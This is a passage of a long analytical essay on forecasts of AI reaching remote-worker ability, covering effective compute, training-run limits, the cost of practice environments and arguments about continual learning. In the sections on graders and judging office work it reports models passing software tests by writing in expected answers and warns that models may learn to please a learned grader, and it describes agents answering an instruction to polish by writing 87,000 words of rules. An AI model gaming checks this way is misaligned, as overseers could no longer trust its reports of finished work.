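| Effective compute (the sum) | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

If GPT-4 took three months to train, a laboratory with five orders of magnitude more effective compute could repeat the training in about a minute. But the two trends add up to only one order of magnitude a year, or four over four years. To reach five, physical compute has to grow by three orders of magnitude, the less certain of Aschenbrenner's two figures.

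He left a further source of progress, which he called "unhobbling", out of the sum because he had no good way to convert it into compute. Unhobbling means changes that let a model use abilities it already has. For example, training on human feedback made people like a small model's answers as much as those of a model more than 100 times its size without that training. Getting a model to reason step by step helped as much on mathematics problems as a more than tenfold increase in compute. METR, an organization that evaluates models, found that a GPT-4 base model completed 5% of its agent tasks. This rose to 20% with the further training GPT-4 had at release, and to nearly 40% with later training and better tools.

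Aschenbrenner thought three more changes of this kind would turn a chatbot into a remote worker. The model would need to learn about the firm, as a new employee does in the first month, and use a computer as people do, including joining calls and sending email. It would also need to work for much longer. GPT-4 could usefully think for a few hundred tokens, which he equated to a few minutes of a person's thought. Several months of thought would take millions of tokens, about four orders of magnitude more.

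To estimate what those tokens might be worth, he used a 2021 study of the board game Hex. AI players in that study could make up for having a tenth of the training compute by using about 16 times more compute while playing. If language models behaved the same way, four orders of magnitude more thinking would be worth about three orders of magnitude more pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That is a big assumption, because Hex has fixed rules and a definite winner, whereas an analyst who spends another month on a market report may only be building on an early mistake.

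### Whether another jump would bring a comparable gain

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He reasoned that if about five orders of magnitude took models from preschool to high school, five more should take them to the level of PhDs and leading experts.

School years are not a unit of ability, so the comparison illustrates the forecast without measuring progress. He also had only one such jump from which to judge the next. Some of that jump came from unhobbling rather than compute, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human feedback and had released GPT-2 without it.

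Under the scaling law, the next jump in ability could also be smaller, because the same multiplication of compute lowers the loss by less each time. With an exponent of 0.05, five orders of magnitude cut the reducible part of the loss by 44%. Five more cut the remainder by 44%, a reduction equal to 25% of the original amount. A smaller fall in loss could still bring an equal gain in ability, and Aschenbrenner had some evidence for steady gains, since OpenAI had reported that performance on coding problems improved predictably over six orders of magnitude of compute. But that trend doesn't show how far along it a model must be to hold a job.

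OpenAI came close to testing the effect of size alone in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5, a large pretrained model that many people found disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This suggests that the jump Aschenbrenner expected depends on later training as well as on size, though one disappointing model doesn't refute the trend.

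For office work, his argument depends even more on unhobbling. He wrote that a drop-in remote worker would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, but "possibly not even that much better". The five orders of magnitude are therefore his estimate of what developers would have by 2027 and of what might produce expert-level AI, not a calculated minimum for office work.

### What had happened by December 2026

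Physical compute has grown about as he expected. Grok 4's training run in mid-2025 was about 25 times the size of GPT-4's, or 1.4 orders of magnitude larger. The largest run that one site could support in late 2026, about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would be 2.4 orders of magnitude larger than GPT-4's. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. Running at 40% of its peak speed for three months, the site could perform 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 2.8 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4's training run used. The forecast of two to three orders of magnitude will probably hold for the largest run a developer could do, though developers may choose to do smaller ones.

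Gains in algorithmic efficiency are harder to check. Several estimates put them at threefold a year. At that rate, efficiency improved by about 1.8 orders of magnitude between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and December 2026, which is on course for Aschenbrenner's best guess of two orders of magnitude by the end of 2027.

A small experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found a slower rate. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient, which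 is a little less than doubling each year. The gain may be larger at full scale or with the methods that companies keep secret. But if most of it comes from data, future gains depend on finding or making better data as well as on better algorithms.

Aschenbrenner saw data as the main threat to his forecast. Developers had already used much of the good text on the internet, and training on the same text again helps only up to a point. He guessed that laboratories would solve this problem with synthetic data and with models that practise on problems, but he thought there was "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

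OpenAI's published record fits a stall followed by a recovery. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of its models, measured on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so it now falls about as much in five months as it used to in three years. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw attributes much of the change to OpenAI catching up after it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed the problem and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast rate won't last, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the algorithmic trend.

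Aschenbrenner expected a small amount of reinforcement learning to teach models to plan and correct themselves, and this is the form of unhobbling that has advanced most. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, three months after his essay. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since then, whereas models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 review of METR's results, reports that the length of task models can complete was doubling about every three and a half months, twice as fast as METR's original estimate.

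But Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have covered work under such limits. This is a poor sign for office work, which is full of situations that nobody has turned into training exercises.

The AI worker that Aschenbrenner forecast doesn't exist yet. Agents carry out long software projects, but none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work in November 2026 performed like an employee. The base models behind those six are far better than GPT-4, which counts against Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a base model not much better than GPT-4 might be enough for such a worker. His deadline for the wider forecast is the end of 2027.

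### The date and the amount of scale

The year 2027 comes from growth rates. The separate claim about scale is that effective compute about five orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4's, along with unhobbling, should produce AI that can do remote jobs. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this means about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP with the algorithms of 2023. That is within about an order of magnitude of Cotra's short-horizon estimate, adjusted for three years of better algorithms, so the two forecasts are less opposed than their reputations suggest.

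If a developer has trained a model as large as one site allowed in late 2026, its effective compute is about 4.2 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. At the recent growth rate of 15-fold per year, reaching five orders of magnitude would take about eight more months. Developers could therefore first properly test the claim about scale in the second half of 2027. The claim is wrong if a model with that much effective compute and good tools still can't do an office job. If slower construction delays such a model until 2029 and it can do the job, the forecast was wrong only about the date.

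Aschenbrenner argued that people should express their uncertainty in orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than in years. He expected effective compute to grow by about ten orders of magnitude over the 2020s and much more slowly from the early 2030s, because companies would by then have exhausted the easy gains from spending more and from designing chips specially for AI. He concluded that AI able to do these jobs would probably arrive this decade or else might take a long time. The supply of compute therefore matters to anyone who thinks the requirement is a few generations larger than he did.

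### How large training runs can get

In 2024, Epoch AI studied four things that might stop training runs from growing before 2030: electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency. Latency is the delay as signals pass through a model and between chips. Past a certain size, it prevents a run from finishing in a reasonable time however many chips the developer adds. Epoch AI put that limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP for the hardware of the time. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. Power would run short first, followed by chips.

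Power still looks like a serious constraint. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates that the leading system in June 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. In a separate study with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. No existing industrial site uses 9 gigawatts, so developers may have to spread each run across several sites.

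According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or a little more than tripled each year. The sites under construction suggest that growth will slow. Growth from Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2026 to Hyperion's 3.7 million in January 2028 would be about 2.2-fold a year. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a developer that wants more computing power than Hyperion at one site in early 2028 would already need to have started building.

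Developers have also made runs larger by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, because a developer that trains for too long loses out to a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Growth would then fall from fivefold to about threefold a year, unless developers compensated by using more chips.

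### Compute is concentrating in a few laboratories

Total computing power matters less to the largest runs than how much of it one company controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five companies were using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Company | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
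| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or fourfold a year. The world's total only tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster because the leading laboratories still used a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. If the two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five.

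After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch AI calculates that to keep up fourfold growth, companies would then have to more than double their spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI is already making the economy grow dramatically faster.

Current spending forecasts fall short of that. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on a podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking about a third of the compute coming online. He put investment at slightly over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028. If investment doubles in two years and chip performance per dollar keeps rising about 49% a year, the amount of computing power added will roughly double each year. In late 2026 it was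 growing 2.5-fold a year.

Spending on computing by the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, has not yet slowed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Companies may also choose to wait. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained numbers that a thief could copy. No incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay doesn't affect current models and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment.

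A six-week pause in pretraining makes little difference to a count of orders of magnitude. When the largest runs grow fivefold a year, six weeks is worth about 20% more compute. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Longer or industry-wide delays would matter more, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend.

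### Dates for the next three orders of magnitude

The table starts from a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026, the most that one site could support at that time. It counts only raw compute.

| Yearly growth | Basis for the rate | One more (5 × 10²⁸) | Two more (5 × 10²⁹) | Three more (5 × 10³⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Largest training runs since 2020 | mid-2028 | late 2029 | early 2031 |
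| 4-fold | OpenAI's total compute, 2024 and 2025 | late 2028 | early 2030 | end of 2031 |
| 3-fold | Past trend, if runs stop getting longer | early 2029 | early 2031 | early 2033 |
| 2.5-fold | Computing power of new chips sold | mid-2029 | early 2032 | mid-2034 |
| 5-fold to the end of 2028, then 1.6-fold | A sharp slowdown | mid-2028 | end of 2031 | end of 2036 |

The last row follows *Slowdown After 2028*, which argues that growth in training compute will be three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029, as spending reaches its limits and natural text runs out. It estimates that repeating the roughly six years of scaling after ChatGPT's release could then take 20 to 25 years.

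Another tenfold increase in training compute looks achievable by 2028 or 2029. It would take the equivalent of 16 million H100s for three months, or 8 million for six. Hyperion alone would need about 13 months, so a developer aiming for mid-2028 would have to link several sites. If OpenAI keeps quadrupling its compute, it will have about 28 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027. If it still uses about half of that for research and training, as it did in 2025, the run would take more than half of that share for six months. OpenAI has tended to use most of its research compute for experiments, so the run would displace other work.

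A second order of magnitude would exceed the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030 in a 2024 study, and a third would fall within the range where Epoch expected latency to stop further growth. Forecasters who think office work needs only one more order of magnitude of raw compute can reasonably expect a developer to reach it before 2030. Those who think it needs two or three have to count on new ways of linking chips, much higher spending or better algorithms. At the recent rate, better algorithms would add about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year, but researchers also need chips for the experiments that lead to those improvements.

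## The case that current models are nearly sufficient

Some people think developers' existing models could already do most office work, without another tenfold increase in training compute. They think the models still need practice at particular jobs, access to employers' files and software, and ways of working that keep them on task for hours or days. Providing these costs money, and practice also uses compute, but none of them requires a larger pretrained model.

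### What Douglas and Bricken argued

Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made this argument in a May 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Bricken expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stalled completely and models never gained general intelligence, because the work is so valuable and data on it is fairly easy to collect. He thought this would be true "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed that existing algorithms were good enough, "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data".

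The argument assumes that algorithms stop improving, but it allows for growth in compute. Douglas expected developers to spend much more on reinforcement learning, and he treated the amount of compute used in training as a rough measure of how much new ability the training adds. The argument also requires a reliable way to tell whether the model has succeeded. In 2025 Douglas thought reinforcement learning had conclusively reached expert reliability only in mathematics and competitive programming, where software can check the answer. Neither man said how much data a job would need.

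When Patel asked what the data would look like, Douglas said that recordings of people's screens would teach a model enough to succeed at long assignments some of the time. Simple outcomes, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it, would then teach it the rest.

Douglas also made a bolder forecast, assuming continued progress. He thought a drop-in white-collar worker was very likely within two years (by May 2027) and almost certain within five.

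Bricken conceded that larger models learn from fewer examples, and he thought current ones were probably still smaller than the brain. He said anyone who wants AGI (artificial general intelligence) has to build a bigger model and pay more to run it. Douglas replied that a model with 100 trillion parameters would learn faster but run too slowly for that to be worthwhile. More data can therefore partly substitute for size. A smaller model needs more examples of each job, but the pair claim that salaries are high enough to justify paying for them.

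Both men work for a company that sells such models. Douglas is also an investor in Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, according to the launch announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*. The announcement lists Patel as another investor and puts US wages at about $18 trillion a year.

### Practice at the job

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, explain how developers build this practice. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the actions a model can take in it. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually software that scores the result. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in its better attempts. A task based on an accounts clerk's work might contain 300 invoices, two of which are the same invoice under different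 supplier names, and the grader would check whether the model found the pair.

A model learns nothing from training on a task it always fails or always completes, because none of its attempts scores higher than the others. The pretrained model must therefore already succeed occasionally, and several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3% before they would train a model on a task. People who think current models are nearly sufficient are in effect claiming that these models already succeed often enough to be trained on most office tasks.

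OpenAI made most of its progress up to late 2025 by further training an existing base model. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o. By then, experts judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a professional's on about 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval test. But these gains took more compute. Douglas noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much for o3 as for o1.

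Graders are the weak point because models can cheat them. Douglas described models that passed software tests by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to such cheating was the most important quality of an environment. Cheating is probably harder to prevent for a market report than for a program, because a report can have every required heading and still reach the wrong conclusion.

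### What one occupation might cost

A cost estimate can start from the number of tasks in an occupation. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test AI models, counts 18,797 tasks in 923 occupations, or about 20 per occupation. The number of practice tasks a model needs for each of those 20 is a guess. The high case below assumes about as many practice tasks in total as the 24,667 coding tasks that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3.2 model.

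Most of the people Barber and Denain interviewed said a practice task costs $200 to $2,000. A replica of a website costs $20,000, and a replica of a product like Slack costs about $300,000.

The compute figure comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025). *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. Compute for one task would therefore cost $480 per training run, or $2,400 if a developer used the task in five runs.

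| For one occupation with 20 listed tasks | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks | 2,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Price per practice task | $200 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of practice tasks | $0.4 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Five software replicas | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Compute | $1 million (one run) | $24 million (five runs) | $60 million (five runs) |
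| Total | $1.5 million | $34.5 million | $111.5 million |

If a clerk costs an employer $50,000 a year, the middle total equals a year's pay for about 700 clerks. That is small for a large occupation but possibly too much for a rare one. The total would be toward the high end for professions whose experts are expensive. At the rate reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), $1,000 buys two and a half hours of an attorney's time.

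Erdil and his co-authors run Mechanize, so they gain if laboratories pay more per task. Their compute figure also uses the retail price of tokens, which is probably more than a laboratory pays to produce them. They predicted that laboratories would soon buy fewer, better tasks, but in a later discussion published by Mechanize, one speaker said laboratories end up wanting very large numbers of cheaper environments.

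The same assumptions give a rough cost for all remote work. If 34% of the listed tasks can be done remotely, as Epoch AI estimated, a developer would need practice tasks for about 6,400 of them. At 500 practice tasks for each, the developer would need 3.2 million in total. Building them would cost about $3.2 billion, and the compute would cost about $7.7 billion. The sum, about $10.9 billion, is a little more than Anthropic spent on compute from July to September 2026.

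One pass through all 3.2 million tasks would produce about 10¹⁴ tokens. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token would need about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce and learn from them. That is somewhat more than Grok 4's whole training run used and about a sixth of the largest run one site could support in late 2026. Five passes would take about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the middle assumptions are right, this view implies that developers can already meet the training requirement. If each task needs ten times as much practice, the requirement rises tenfold.

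Experts may be harder to find than chips. At five hours of expert time per task, 3.2 million tasks would keep about 8,000 people busy for a year. One company founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that already pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI.

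### Access to files and software

Practice can teach a model how clerks match invoices, but it has to look in a firm's records to find out that the warehouse there signs off late in December. Douglas thought in 2025 that missing context was holding agents back more than unreliability was. When Patel complained that models weren't much help with his podcast, Bricken asked whether he had given them enough context and the tools to find more.

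With the necessary access, a model can work out how to do something that nobody has explained to it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights and knob, and wrote six games that ran on the first try.

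Two of Mercor's tests give a rough measure of how much finding information matters. TechInformed reported in early 2026 that the best model scored 67% on professional tasks that required no tools. In the second test, agents had to work across documents, spreadsheets, email, chat and calendars, and the best agent completed 24% of the tasks on its first attempt. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the agents' biggest failing was tracking down information across several places.

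The 43-point gap is probably an upper limit on what better-organized information could add, because the tasks in the second test may also be harder. The result also counts against the simplest version of the argument, because Mercor had given the agents every file they needed and they still failed three-quarters of the tasks. Giving an agent access to a firm's records is of limited use until the agent is good at searching them, which also takes practice.

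### Long runs, notes and teams

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Long assignments fill the window, and older systems then made the model replace its history with a summary. Each summary can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model in the company's coding tool, Codex, instead keeps notes from one window to the next and can search earlier windows for anything the notes leave out.

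Having a second system check an agent's work can also help without changing the model. OpenAI tested its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on computer tasks chosen to provoke unsafe behavior. The model failed 22.0% of the time alone and 4.3% of the time with an automatic reviewer. That is a large improvement in safety, but the test didn't measure how much work the model completed. The newer Astra failed only 2.4% of the time without the reviewer, so better training reduced failures slightly more than checking did.

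Repeated attempts help less than one might expect. On Mercor's second test, the best agents reached only 40% when they had eight tries at each task. They would have reached 89% if each try had an independent 24% chance of success. Agents therefore tend to fail the same tasks each time, and even a checker that always chose the best of the eight attempts couldn't raise the score above 40%. To do better, the agents would need different methods, better information or more training.

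Agents can now work for much longer, though here both the models and the way they are set up have changed. In June 2026, Mollick reported in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that an earlier Fable model worked for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long. By November, Fable 5.2 had led more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system, according to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026). An Anthropic engineer started it with an empty folder, and the resulting system ran on a laptop and had file storage, windows and a login screen.

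Mollick's own team of agents did less well on a vaguer assignment. They built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, but the quality was uneven, so he told them to stop building and polish what they had. They responded by creating a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules. An agent can check whether an operating system starts, but it has no equally simple test for whether a world is polished enough.

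### Who thinks the threshold is close

Elon Musk made the broadest claim. On the *Moonshots* podcast in January 2026, he said of white-collar jobs that AI "can do probably half or more of those jobs right now" (Singju Post, 2026). He defined white-collar work as anything short of "shaping atoms". He attributed the lack of visible change to inertia, saying that firms keep employing people until a competitor that uses more AI beats them. Musk gave no test or count for the figure, and his company sells the Grok models. Earlier in the interview, he said that he was spending a lot of time on chip design, which is white-collar work by his definition, and would like to hand it to AI "soon enough".

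In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model handles "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". That claim compares Astra with other models, not with employees. OpenAI also credits targeted training for professional settings, the method Douglas and Bricken recommended. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and said AGI had arrived, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. Pachocki, the chief scientist, made the much smaller claim that Astra was the automated research intern he had wanted. OpenAI has a financial interest in customers believing either claim.

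Latent Space's testers called Astra one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right". They used more than 20 billion tokens on practical projects, in which Astra trained models, labeled data, read logs, fixed faults and often managed 20 to 50 other agents at once. One agent cost about $6 an hour, so 50 would cost about $300 an hour. The testers had early access and said that OpenAI had been the most generous with trial limits. They compared Astra's work with that of a junior engineer, in a field full of quick, checkable results, where models should succeed first if the argument for practice is right.

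Mollick's claim is the most carefully defined. He defines AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there and calls it "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well below human ability in some areas. His definition explicitly excludes dealing with other people, as well as most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. A model could therefore meet his definition and still not be a drop-in remote worker.

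He had early access to Fable 5.2. He had applied the same label in April 2025 to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which he said were unreliable at some tasks (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November 2026 he no longer thought the gaps were about simple errors. He had asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course, and its first version was accurate but joyless. The model fixed each fault he pointed out within minutes, but it hadn't found any of them itself, so an employer would still need someone to find them.

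### Many narrow workers or one general worker

Patel asked Douglas and Bricken whether developers would have to spend a decade building separate training for every skill. If so, they might end up with hundreds of narrow AI systems, none able to do a job it hadn't been trained for. Some sellers of training data expect something like this. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, a post announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, Foody (2026) writes that every job "will need its own agents".

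The simplest reply is that enough narrow skills would be as useful as general intelligence. A firm that needs a bookkeeper doesn't care whether the model learned bookkeeping from general intelligence or from 10,000 exercises. A developer can also train one model on the exercises for all the jobs, and that model could then fill any of them.

But this works only if the exercises cover everything a job involves, and a list of 20 tasks probably won't. Mechanize's founders would profit from job-by-job training, yet they told Patel that they didn't expect AI to do "literally everything" for about 20 years, which they distinguished from doing most remote work.

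Douglas's stronger reply was that skills start to transfer to other tasks once training is broad enough. Developers used to adapt GPT-2 to one task at a time, but GPT-4 later outperformed those specialized models across their tasks. He expected reinforcement learning to follow the same course.

There is some evidence that models can do tasks they weren't trained for. Anthropic had never used reinforcement learning to teach Claude to investigate other models, but with the right tools Claude found a flaw that researchers had hidden in one. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier versions did, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. Both examples come from Anthropic, though, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that practice at mathematics transfers less well to other abilities.

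To help settle the question, a developer could train a model on practice tasks from 300 occupations, test it on 50 others, and then repeat the exercise with 600 training occupations. If scores on the unpracticed occupations rose almost as fast as scores on the practiced ones, the model would be becoming a general worker, and the last few hundred jobs would be cheap to add. If scores on the unpracticed occupations barely moved, each new occupation would keep costing tens of millions of dollars. The developer could also place the model in a job whose listed tasks it had all practiced and record where it failed over several months. If it repeatedly failed at work that nobody had thought to list, training on each job's listed tasks would not be a substitute for general ability.

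Outsiders can't yet run such a test across the economy. Mercor found public benchmarks for only 208 of the 923 occupations and about 5% of their tasks. The closest existing test is Epoch AI's trial on its own work, in which all six models fell short.

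## The case that learning and judgement are missing, not scale

A list of 20 tasks per occupation leaves out whatever a worker learns after starting the job. Some researchers and commentators think AI systems can't yet hold office jobs mainly because they lack this kind of learning. They expect a larger model of the same kind to start each assignment at a higher level, but still to remember almost nothing from one month to the next and to be weak at work whose quality nobody can check quickly.

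### What an employee learns and a model doesn't

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of this argument in June 2025, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to build tools to help produce the show. He asked models to make automatic transcripts readable, choose clips to post and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short tasks that begin and end with text and so should suit a language model.

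He argued that models may start out better than the average person at such tasks, but people improve. His editors noticed small things for themselves, thought about what the audience liked and changed how they worked. A model can't do this, because its weights stay fixed after training.

Patel did see models learn within a session. After he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the new versions, its suggestions improved, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. A user can write instructions for the next session, but Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong, a method that wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

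Patel therefore rejected Trenton Bricken's claim that firms could automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stopped. He thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away in that case. Models would do many of the tasks, but firms would still hire people for the jobs.

In December 2025 Dwarkesh Patel argued against training models in practice environments. In an essay excerpted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that models will either soon learn on the job, which would make it pointless to teach them Excel in advance, or they won't, which would mean that AGI isn't close. This leaves out a middle case, in which a model could practise common software in advance and rely on notes for the rest. A firm might find that good enough for many jobs. Patel expected progress to be gradual. He predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that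 a laboratory would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

By November 2026, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million award. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He still thinks models lack the basic ability to learn, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI-run research will supply what is missing.

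The jobs' different requirements help explain the contrast. Everything a mathematician needs for a proof is in the problem and the published literature, and a computer can check the result. A video editor needs to know what one particular host and his audience enjoy, which nobody has fully written down. But the contrast comes from one employer's experience, and Patel also said that GPT-6 does basically everything far better than GPT-3. Years of larger training runs and better methods have improved models at nearly all tasks, including the ones they still do badly.

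### Doubts about another hundredfold

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He expected that a further hundredfold increase in scale, about one generation, would make models different but would not transform what they can do. He thought the field was returning to an age of research, in which progress depends on new ideas.

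Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and is likely to have the better career. He thought models resembled the first student, because developers had trained them on enormous numbers of similar problems. If he is right, high scores on practised tasks are weak evidence of how well a model will handle an unfamiliar one. But he gave no measurement of how fast this weakness shrinks as models grow, which a forecast of the training requirement would need.

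Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, had told Patel a month earlier that useful agents were about a decade away. Willison quotes him defining an agent as something "almost like an employee or an intern" and saying that current systems could not fill that role. Karpathy's reasons included poor use of computers and the lack of lasting memory, problems he called tractable but difficult. Agents have since become much better at using computers and at working unsupervised for days, sooner than he expected, but they have made less progress on memory.

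### Why training favours work that software can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and software can often test a program within minutes. According to Epoch AI, the measures that show AI progress speeding up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Its researchers caution that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

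In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, a conversation with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Patel said that benchmarks and training environments are not fundamentally different, so developers can't easily train for what they can't benchmark. His extreme example was group theory, the study of symmetry that grew out of Évariste Galois's work on equations. Mathematicians and physicists took about a century to find out how useful it was. The experts of Galois's day rejected his papers, so a model trained on their verdicts would have learned to avoid such ideas.

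Feedback on office work is often too slow for training. If a model drafts a sales strategy for a firm, the model's developer can't tell whether the strategy was good until the firm has tried it for several months, and even then a new competitor or a price change might explain the result. Comparing 64 attempts, as in Erdil and colleagues' estimate of training costs, would require 64 similar firms to each try a different strategy.

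An expert can grade the drafts instead, but if the expert earns $100 an hour and spends an hour on each of 64 attempts, grading costs $6,400 per task, compared with $480 for the compute in that estimate. Grading each task's attempts once for the 3.2 million practice tasks in the earlier calculation for all remote work would cost about $20 billion, nearly twice that calculation's total. A developer could train a second model to imitate the experts' grading, but the first model may then learn to produce work that the second model scores highly rather than work that helps the firm.

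Vague goals cause a different problem. An employer who asks for "a clear summary for the board" wants the writer to work out which facts the board needs, and two good managers may disagree about which those are. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discussed in November 2026, argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning such goals into measures that a model can't cheat.

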